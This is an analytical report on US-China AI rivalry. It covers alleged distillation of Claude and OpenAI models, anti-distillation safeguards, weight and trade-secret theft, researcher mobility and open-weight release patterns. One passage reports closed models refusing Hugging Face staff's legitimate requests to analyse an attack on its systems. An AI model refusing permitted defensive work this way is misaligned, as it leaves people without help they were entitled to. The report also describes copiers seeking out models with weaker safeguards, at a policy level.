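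Some Chinese models' answers about their origins also suggest that they were distilled from American models. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences got several models to depart from their usual answers about who made them. Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Anthropic's Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator, according to Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. But a model could pick up such answers from the many chatbot conversations that people have posted online, without its developer deliberately collecting them. Jamestown accepts that some of this distillation may not have been adversarial.

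### What Anthropic and OpenAI found in their logs

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the accounts broke its rules regardless of what their users did with the answers.

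Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses and account records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own services. The case against MiniMax seems the most persuasive, because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and the timing fitted MiniMax's public product plans. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's launch.

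Other American companies had made similar complaints. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to TechInformed. Google reported more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying its Gemini models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those counts, on the assumption that Alibaba and Moonshot were active for all three months.

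| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

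Alibaba accounts for about four fifths of the total, but DeepSeek was active at more than half Alibaba's average rate during the two weeks Anthropic counted. The other two developers were MiniMax and SenseTime. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so a developer can distil a model without an account with its owner.

In June, Anthropic had already attributed 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June to Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a summary by the American think tank SCSP. The periods overlap, so the two Alibaba figures should not be added together.

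The number of exchanges also doesn't show how many training examples a developer collected. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it already had, and several developers used Claude to grade other models' work. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned its replies as if their own models had written them. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the replies for training. It was short of computing power in July, so it may also have relayed requests simply to serve its customers.

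If this is true, people who tested those models through their developers' own services may sometimes have been testing Claude. This could have made the Chinese models seem closer to the frontier than they were. It would not affect the American government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, because CAISI ran the model on its own machines. According to Anthropic, one relayed request, for an analysis of surveillance footage from Chengdu, came from a user with likely links to the Chinese army.

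The reported volumes are large enough to matter for training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in its own distillation experiment with R1. Alibaba's average traffic would have supplied that many in half a day if every exchange had been usable. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February are less than a fifth of that number.

OpenAI's report of 30 September concerns a much smaller campaign. According to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said the activity began on 1 July and rose sharply on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests. By 28 July OpenAI had shut down a wider network of over 15,000 users. It linked a core part of the campaign to individuals associated with Moonshot, which is a weaker claim than saying that the company ran it. The surge came more than a week after Moonshot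 launched Kimi K3, too late to help train it.

The companies that published these figures also own the logs behind them. SCSP, which shares their concern about copying, describes the exchange counts as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified. An auditor with access to the logs could count the accounts and requests, but would also need the developers' training data to find out what they did with the answers. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because the company supports export controls and argues that distillation explains progress that others take as evidence that the controls have failed.

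### The American government's account

In September the National Security Agency, the cyber-defence agency CISA and the FBI made broader claims in an advisory they issued together, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development and consider DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of the data.

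The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the strategy. But a developer can collect many answers and still get most of its model's ability from its own pretraining.

Some of the details are doubtful too. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used American models including GPT-5 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5's release still falls outside the period they give. They also list gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had itself released to the public, among Moonshot's sources.

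The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3, much as Michael Kratsios had claimed in July. Anthropic's September account gives this claim little support. It mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's. The agencies may have evidence from other sources, and Anthropic may have missed some of Moonshot's activity.

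The agencies say that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them. According to Reuters' sources, American officials raised the accusations with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July, so Beijing knew of them by then.

### What the Chinese side says

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The accused companies have often not replied to reporters. For example, Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment before the outlet published a July article on K3 and distillation.

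In Chengdu, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard way of developing AI. They said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of their outputs, which suggests that they also find the distinction unclear.

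Reuters also points out that distillation is legal and common in other countries. The American complaint is about distillation without permission and, in many cases, through fraudulent accounts. Breaking a seller's terms may make a customer liable for breach of contract, and paying with a stolen card is a crime, but neither makes it theft to train a model on another model's answers. Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It is awkward for American developers to object to unauthorised copying because they trained their models on other people's writing, often without asking.

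The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. If it is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, as an American official told Reuters, the gap should widen once American companies make their models harder to copy. That effect will be difficult to isolate, because tighter chip controls since November should also widen the gap.

### A reported move from Claude to OpenAI's model

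On 12 October Anthropic announced that new safeguards had reduced the amount of Claude's reasoning extracted by distillers by about 90 to 99 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the figure comes from internal evaluations and that Anthropic does not know how long the safeguards will hold. The figure may leave out extraction that Anthropic fails to detect, so part of the fall could be due to distillers becoming better at hiding.

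Even a 99 per cent cut could leave enough exchanges to be useful. If it applied evenly, it would leave about 1.5 million of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba from May to July, nearly twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. A 90 per cent cut would leave 15 million.

Later that month The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, an upgraded version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its unnamed sources had direct knowledge of the matter, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. None of the three companies immediately responded to Reuters. IBTimes UK adds that, according to sources cited in the reporting, Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the Chinese developers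 towards OpenAI because its defences were looser. The claim remains unverified, since nobody has published logs or training data that would support it.

Even if both developers used Astra, Anthropic's safeguards may not have been the reason. Astra was new in September and among the strongest models on sale, so copiers would have wanted its answers anyway. MiniMax, for example, had switched to a new Claude model within a day. Moonshot was probably using OpenAI's models already. OpenAI traced the campaign against its models back to July, and the American agencies list several OpenAI models among Moonshot's earlier sources.

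Zhipu's reported behaviour is better evidence that copiers look for weakly protected models. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to collect cyber skills from Fable before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, but gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to another American company's leading model and to Anthropic's own Opus 4.6, expressly because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. They used the other company's model to solve security problems and Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions.

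Anthropic is again the only source, but this account includes the copiers' stated reason, not just the timing of a switch. Zhipu then published GLM-5.3's weights, and the US government's testing centre judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. If Anthropic is right, Zhipu publicly released skills that it could not get from one closed model and got from another instead.

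When several companies sell models of similar ability, how hard that ability is to copy depends on the least protected model. Suppose, for illustration, that a copier could collect the answers it needs for $10 million from one supplier or $1 million from another. If the first supplier's safeguards raised its figure to $100 million, the copier could still pay the second $1 million. A third supplier could lower the copier's cost but not raise it. Extra suppliers matter less if the least protected model is well behind the best, because the copier then gets only older abilities.

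Competition also discourages suppliers from protecting their models. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from using Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* reports that an Anthropic executive acknowledged the company would probably lose some business to competitors and estimated the effect on revenue at the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A supplier that acts alone bears the full cost of its safeguards, and copiers can still buy access from a competitor.

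Anthropic has asked other developers and cloud platforms to act as well. OpenAI did so in November, but Moonshot has reportedly turned to Google and Meta models, which suggests it may have moved to suppliers with weaker safeguards.

### Theft of weights and trade secrets

Two early leaks of model weights came from people who had legitimate access. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024 weights from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak seems to have involved a foreign government.

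*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and co-authors, identified 38 ways an attacker might reach a developer's weights and defined five levels of security. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Nevo and his co-authors thought developers would need years of work and help from governments to reach the highest level. The report assessed what attackers could do rather than what they had done, and developers have had more than two years since then to improve their security.

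Methods are also worth stealing. The New York Times reported in 2024 that an intruder had read OpenAI employees' discussions of their technology on an internal forum in 2023 but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI's executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

The clearest case linked to China is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. From May 2022 he copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, while secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. American prosecutors charged him in March 2024. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government, and seven of stealing trade secrets.

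Ding took designs and know-how, not the weights of a finished model, so a rival developer with these files would still have needed to obtain or manufacture the chips. His conviction does not show that any Chinese developer used Google's files to build a better system.

Two later cases are less directly about AI rivalry between states. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential files about its Grok models before accepting a job at OpenAI. If the allegation is true, competition between two American companies was enough to motivate him, without any rivalry between states. In February 2026 federal prosecutors charged three Silicon Valley engineers with taking confidential files on processor security, rather than AI models, from Google and other companies and sending some of them to Iran.

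Court cases are a poor guide to how often theft occurs. Prosecutors can most easily catch an employee who lives in the United States and leaves records on a company computer. A foreign intelligence service might copy a set of weights without anyone noticing. The number of convictions could stay low while theft increases, or rise only because companies get better at detecting it.

### What simulation games can add

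Researchers have also used role-playing games to study how an AI race might go. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies competing to build extremely powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of three facilitators who ran 43 of these games between September 2020 and July 2024. Theft of weights or secret methods was among the most common events in the games. Teams usually formed blocs along national lines, and several often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time.

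The games show that people asked to win a race soon think of theft and often consider it worth the risk. They cannot measure how often real governments would attempt theft or succeed, because the rules help determine whether a theft works and players who are caught do not face prison or war. The findings also come from a structured discussion among the facilitators, who may remember dramatic games better than dull ones.

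A better experiment could separate the number of rivals from the intensity of their rivalry. The organisers could randomly assign similar players to games with three or six teams, and tell players in half the games of each size that relations between the governments were friendly. If theft rose with hostility but not with the number of teams, that would be some evidence about players' motives, although the results would still depend on the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had other aims, such as identifying recurring strategies and lessons for policymakers.

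### Researchers who move between countries

Researchers take know-how with them when they move, without necessarily stealing anything. MacroPolo, an American think tank, tracked where researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, studied and worked. Among those it classed as top-tier, the share working in the United States fell from 59 per cent in 2019 to 42 per cent in 2022, while the share working in China rose from 11 to 28 per cent. The share working outside their home country fell from 55 to 42 per cent.

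China's gain in researchers does not seem to have come mainly from people returning from America. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still were in 2025. China also trained many more researchers who stayed. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, at Stanford's Hoover Institution, studied the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

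These counts give a new graduate the same weight as the head of a frontier project, although one experienced person may have far more unpublished know-how than dozens of students. In 2025 Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher at Google, joined ByteDance to lead work on its AI models, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent. Neither move implies that the researcher took documents.

Hostility between states could reduce the movement of researchers or redirect it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, which would make it harder for them to learn from colleagues there. American suspicion of Chinese engineers could instead increase movement by persuading some who would otherwise have stayed to return to China. The number of developers in China probably matters too, since each new one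 is another possible employer for a researcher thinking of returning.

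## Who publishes methods and weights, and who builds on them

Engineers who change AI companies now take with them know-how that leading developers would often have published a few years ago. Google researchers published a paper describing the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, design and sources of training text. The theory of the follower's motive predicts that leaders will keep their work private while developers behind them give models away. Releases since 2023 fit the prediction about leaders much better than the one about followers.

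### What leaders stopped publishing

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave the model's test results but left out its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that GPT-4 had been hard to develop and that many companies wanted to do the same. OpenAI's closest competitors at the time were American, so its secrecy probably had more to do with the number of companies in the field than with rivalry between states.

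Google took longer to restrict its papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying papers on generative AI by six months if it considered them strategically important. Followers trail the leaders by about that long, so the delay could matter a good deal to a developer waiting for the method, but it matters less to one that can rediscover the method or hire someone who knows it.

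Chinese developers now publish much of what leading American developers withhold. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) compares DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5. All four developers released their model's weights, design and code, and published a technical report within three weeks of launch. American developers can read these reports too. A method that DeepSeek publishes also helps OpenAI, so it may spread widely without narrowing the gap between the two companies.

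In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Models whose developers had disclosed their training data and made it available fell from 79 per cent of downloads in 2022 to about 40 per cent in 2025. If better data accounts for most recent progress, as Epoch AI suspects, a release that includes weights and methods but not data leaves out what a competitor would most want.

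### Rank and openness

The table shows what the main developers made public and where they stood at the time.

| Developer | Release | Position at release | What it made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | Leader | Access and test results |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss, August 2025 | Leader, but with much stronger models of its own | Weights |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Leader | Access and safety test results |
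| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Leader | Access (weights only for its smaller Gemma models) |
| Meta | Llama 2 to Llama 4, 2023 to 2025 | Follower | Weights, with licence conditions |
| Meta | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Follower, about two months behind | Access |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Follower, with stronger models of its own | Weights |
| DeepSeek | R1, January 2025 | Follower | Weights and a detailed paper |
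| Alibaba | Qwen3, April 2025 | Follower | Weights and a technical report |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Follower, close to the lead | Weights and a technical report, with licence conditions |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Follower, three to six months behind | Weights |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2-Flash, December 2025 | Follower | Weights |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | Follower | Weights |

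None of these companies published the weights of its best model while it held the lead. When leaders released weights, they chose models well below their best. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss two days before GPT-5. By December 2025, 22 open-weight models from five Chinese developers ranked above the larger gpt-oss model in users' votes, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. The ranking overstates the gap. The top open-weight model, GLM-4.6, led gpt-oss by 74 points, which means users would prefer its answer in about 60 per cent of direct comparisons, and gpt-oss scored slightly higher on an index of automatic tests.

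It is harder to predict whether developers behind the leaders will publish their weights. ByteDance trails the American leaders but keeps its strongest models closed. Alibaba did the same with Qwen3-Max in 2025, as did Mistral with Medium 3. A developer that is behind can still earn money from a closed model if it has customers who will use it anyway. ByteDance has a very popular chatbot, and Alibaba runs China's largest cloud business. Meta, by contrast, published Llama's weights. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2024 that this did not undercut the company's income because selling access to models was not its business.

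Meta later closed its models and then partly reopened them. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* attributes the closure to the poor reception of Llama 4 in 2025. The model Meta withheld, Muse Spark, was closer to the frontier than the Chinese open-weight models of the same month, so Meta also had more to protect. Without that, the closure would seem to contradict the theory, since Meta had fallen further behind.

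On 10 August 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a laptop, and promised to release those of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. It did so on 15 October with Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). By then Meta had stronger models that were available only through its own services, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026).

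Moonshot AI has kept its models open but tightened their terms as it has approached the lead. Kimi K2's licence required companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to credit the model. K3's licence instead requires companies that sell models as a service to negotiate a separate agreement if their revenue exceeds $20 million a year, a twelfth of the old limit. This is roughly what the theory predicts for a follower whose model has become more valuable. But Alibaba and DeepSeek moved the other way in 2025, putting more permissive licences on stronger models.

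The effects of rank and nationality are also hard to separate, because every leader in the table is American and most of the followers are Chinese. The exceptions help a little. Meta and the French company Mistral published weights while they were behind, so Chinese developers aren't the only ones that do this. Baidu, a Chinese search company, kept its models closed until June 2025. The best test would be a Chinese developer with a clear lead in general ability, but no Chinese developer has had one yet.

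### Why Chinese developers publish

China's diplomatic statements promote open-source AI and "equal rights to develop and use AI", which Meinhardt and colleagues describe as an implicit contrast with American export controls and closed models. The Chinese government has supported open source since at least its national AI plan of 2017. A more recent policy document encouraged universities to count open-source contributions alongside publications when they assess researchers, and some local governments have offered money to projects that work with open-source communities.

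But officials mostly created favourable conditions and did not pay companies directly to publish weights. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, seems to have had little or no direct state support before its V3 model attracted attention. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium only after that. Liang had already given his reasons for publishing in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, saying that a closed model gives only a temporary advantage and that publishing earns respect and attracts talented people. In 2017, Bostrom gave much the same explanation for why American companies published.

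Competition within China best explains some decisions to publish weights. More than a dozen Chinese organisations release powerful open models, so a company that stays closed has to persuade customers to pay for something that several competitors give away. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but in June 2025 the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models, after DeepSeek and Alibaba had released strong models under permissive licences. Meinhardt and colleagues link the reversal to this domestic pressure, which would exist even if relations with the United States were friendly.

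A shortage of computing power gives companies another reason to publish. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business of their own, so they rely on other companies' machines to reach many customers. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers to K3 until others could run the model. Scarce chips have also encouraged designs like K3's that need less computation, which are also cheaper for outsiders to run. Alibaba has a large cloud business but still publishes many Qwen models. These free models attract customers who may then pay for its cloud services.

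Foreign customers may also refuse to send their data to a service in China. If they can run the weights on their own machines, they don't have to trust the developer with their data, although they still have to trust the model. DoorDash, an American delivery company, told congressional investigators that it checks the files of Chinese models before using them and treats the models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). Control over data is also valuable to customers who don't suspect the developer of working for a foreign state. By March 2025, at least 72 Chinese local government agencies had put localised versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems.

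Each explanation implies something different about when companies will publish.

| Explanation | What should happen if it matters most | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Desire to weaken American companies | Companies publish models that they could have sold at a profit | Little direct evidence, and DeepSeek published before officials took notice |
| Competition among Chinese companies | A company publishes soon after a domestic competitor releases something similar | Baidu's reversal fits |
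| Scarce computing power | Companies with plenty of chips stay closed | Moonshot and ByteDance fit, but Alibaba does not |
| Distrust of Chinese services | Companies that sell mostly abroad publish more than those that sell at home | Foreign companies do run their own copies, but so do Chinese agencies |
| State encouragement | Companies publish less when the government's attitude changes | China's draft export rules may provide a test |

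The new American limits on overseas data centres could help test the third explanation, that scarce computing power drives openness. Moonshot rents most of its computing power, while Alibaba owns a great deal. If the explanation is right, Moonshot should go on publishing its best models while Alibaba withholds more of its own. The share of its best models that each company publishes would be a better measure than the number of releases, because a company with fewer chips will also train fewer models.

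My own reading would put domestic competition and scarce computing power ahead of any wish to harm American companies.

Rivalry between the states may have indirectly encouraged many releases, even if no developer published a model for political reasons, because export controls cause part of the chip shortage and political tension causes part of the distrust. Government support for open source may not last. Xi Jinping warned about AI's advance in the same speech in which he encouraged open source, and The Wire China suggested that limits on open weights might now be necessary.

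### How American companies and officials responded

Before 2025, the American debate about open weights focused mostly on their dangers. Meinhardt and colleagues argue that DeepSeek's R1 was pivotal in changing this, although some of the shift was already under way. President Trump called R1 "a wake-up call". The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described open models as strategically valuable, encouraged American developers to produce them, and called for stronger export controls. The government therefore wanted to spread American models widely while keeping the chips needed to train competing ones out of China.

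The following month, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. DeepSeek's release of R1 probably at least hastened that decision. Eleven days after R1 came out, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Reddit users that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though he added that changing course was not its highest priority. He announced the gpt-oss project in March, months before the Action Plan, so the plan can't have caused the decision.

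When Meta's Mark Zuckerberg released Muse Glimmer in 2026, he argued that the United States should ease its restrictions on training data so that American open models could compete with foreign ones. He also defended distillation and said that blocking foreign open models would not work, but he wanted to keep export controls on advanced chips, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*. In the same month, the Trump administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two sources in a Reuters report that The Straits Times published as *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). If so, open models face less government scrutiny than closed ones, even though nobody can recall them once they are released.

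Amazon's first open-weight model, Ergo, appeared on 1 December with 1.1 trillion parameters. Ron Diamant, a vice president in Amazon's chip division, said that no American company with Amazon's reputation offered such a model, and that Amazon had "decided to plug that hole" (Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026)). Another Amazon executive, Peter DeSantis, said that cloud customers were worried about new American rules that might block Chinese models or make companies disclose that they use them (ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026)). Hostility between the American and Chinese governments can create demand for an American open model that does much the same job as a Chinese one.

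Amazon also had commercial reasons. It released Ergo alongside a new chip for running it, and sells access through its own cloud at $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Ergo's licence restricts resale by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue, a limit much like K3's. Both developers want people to use their models widely, but don't want large competitors to take the income from hosting them.

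In November, Republicans on two House committees published a report on American companies' dependence on Chinese open-weight models. According to Uren, one of its main recommendations was that the United States support its own open models as well as obstruct China's. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), Simon Hedlin had already proposed making safer open-weight models a national priority.

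The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law only if they promise to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent tests of their risks. Leading American companies want this protection so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. A regular schedule would let businesses plan around American open-weight models, which have so far appeared irregularly.

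Such models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and unlikely to undermine the companies' paid products. The Manhattan Institute believes that some models meet all three conditions but concedes that the range is narrow. To stay ahead of the best Chinese open-weight models, an American company would have to publish its older models within about six to eight months. Publication would also give distillers unlimited access to those models, which is one reason the leading companies keep even their old ones closed. Under the agreement, companies would protect their newest abilities better and release slightly older ones sooner.

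The evidence that American releases prompted Chinese ones is weaker. Many Chinese developers started from Meta's Llama in 2023, and Alibaba published its first Qwen weights about two weeks after Llama 2. That timing suggests Meta's example may have mattered, but Alibaba must have trained the model before it saw Llama 2. By 2025 Chinese companies were publishing so often that almost any release would have followed an American one closely. Convincing evidence would require internal records or a public change of plan, like Altman's after R1.

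### What downloads can measure

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records of weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 models accounted for 97.6 per cent of all downloads.

Automated software keeps downloading old models even when no one uses them, which distorts download counts. The program vLLM, for instance, fetched a small model from Meta's OPT family whenever its developers ran certain tests. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted a download only if it came within a year of the model's creation. The table shows the resulting shares of downloads by where the developer or group that uploaded each model is based.

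| Home of the uploader | Share since 2020 | Share for models created from August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated users | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| India | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| France | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Germany | 4.2% | 0.4% |

China narrowly led the United States in downloads over the last year, but the two countries together account for only a third of the total. Most of the other downloads were of models uploaded by individuals and online groups to which the study assigned no country. Many of them repackage other developers' models, for example by compressing them to run on home computers. One such group, lmstudio-community, had 16.4 per cent of recent downloads, nearly as much as all of China. If most of the models it repackaged were American,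 crediting those downloads to the original developers could put the United States ahead.

The figures also cover every kind of open model, including image generators and small models that classify text. Half of the models downloaded in 2025 had fewer than about 406 million parameters, which makes them thousands of times smaller than K3. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the spread of frontier abilities.

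China accounted for 41 per cent of downloads between February 2025 and February 2026, and the United States for 36.5 per cent, according to a Hugging Face report cited by the Manhattan Institute. Both shares are more than double those reported by Longpre and colleagues, which suggests that Hugging Face assigned a country to many downloads that they had not. The difference is therefore not evidence that China's share more than doubled in a few months.

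These shares identify who made a model but not who downloaded it, which is their most serious gap for studying diffusion. They cannot show whether Qwen is spreading in Indonesia or only in California. Longpre and colleagues call downloads "at best proxies for real usage". A cloud company may download a model once and serve it to millions of people, while a student may download ten models without running any of them.

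Records from services that run models reflect actual use more closely, but they are also biased. OpenRouter, an American company, passes customers' requests to many models. Uren reports that in August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60 per cent of the tokens that American customers sent through it. By early December, Chinese developers' models were producing about 75 per cent of all tokens on the service and American ones 17 per cent, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026). But many customers of OpenAI or Anthropic buy directly from those companies, so OpenRouter's figures don't include them.

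Broader measures still favour American companies. UA.News cites an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, which found that American models accounted for 81 per cent of AI app downloads in the third quarter of 2026. Cheap models also have a larger share of tokens than of revenue. If American tokens cost ten times as much as Chinese ones on average, a token split of 75 per cent Chinese to 17 per cent American would give American companies about 69 per cent of the two countries' combined revenue. Chinese weights may therefore dominate among programmers who choose their own models, while American services keep most of the public and most of the revenue.

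### Companies and governments that build on foreign weights

How often developers adapt a model is better evidence of use, because adapting one takes some work. Meinhardt and colleagues report that 63 per cent of the new adapted models on Hugging Face in September 2025 started from a Chinese model. In one of the clearest commercial cases, the American company Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own closed coding model on the weights of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

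Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model when AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its staff asked leading closed models for help in analysing the attack, but safeguards meant to keep criminals from using the models for hacking blocked the requests. The staff instead ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own servers. It was a weaker model, but more useful for this work because it lacked those limits.

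Government-backed projects in Japan, a US ally, and Singapore, a US partner, have built on Chinese weights. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, built Rakuten AI 3.0 on DeepSeek V3 with support from a government programme to strengthen Japan's own AI industry. It presented the model in December 2025 as a large model designed for the Japanese language. Singapore's national AI programme used American models from Meta and Google for earlier versions of Sea-Lion, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, and then adapted Alibaba's Qwen3 for a later version.

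Language probably mattered more than diplomacy in Singapore's choice. Alibaba says Qwen3 supports 119 languages and dialects, which makes it a better starting point for a regional project than a model trained mostly on English. The cases of Singapore and Japan both fit the simpler explanation that a strong free model spreads to anyone who finds it useful. They don't fit the theory that fear makes states copy their main opponent, since Singapore has no quarrel with the United States and Japan borrowed from a neighbour it distrusts.

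These projects leave Japan and Singapore partly dependent on China. Each can keep its existing weights whatever the Chinese government does, but may need a new Chinese release to keep up with the frontier. Singapore's choice may also bring Alibaba more cloud customers across Southeast Asia.

### Two coalitions and the countries between them

On 16 July 2026, the day Moonshot launched K3, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) (People's Daily, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa and Ethiopia, but no major Western democracy, according to AI Central's *China Plants The Flag*. China had first proposed the organisation a year earlier.

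Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, which China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also reports. That is 1,000 a year, or about 36 places for each of the other 28 founding countries if only they shared them. This is a small number for a country that wants AI in its schools and clinics, though a few dozen well-chosen engineers could help a government run an open model. China also plans centres to help regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, use AI.

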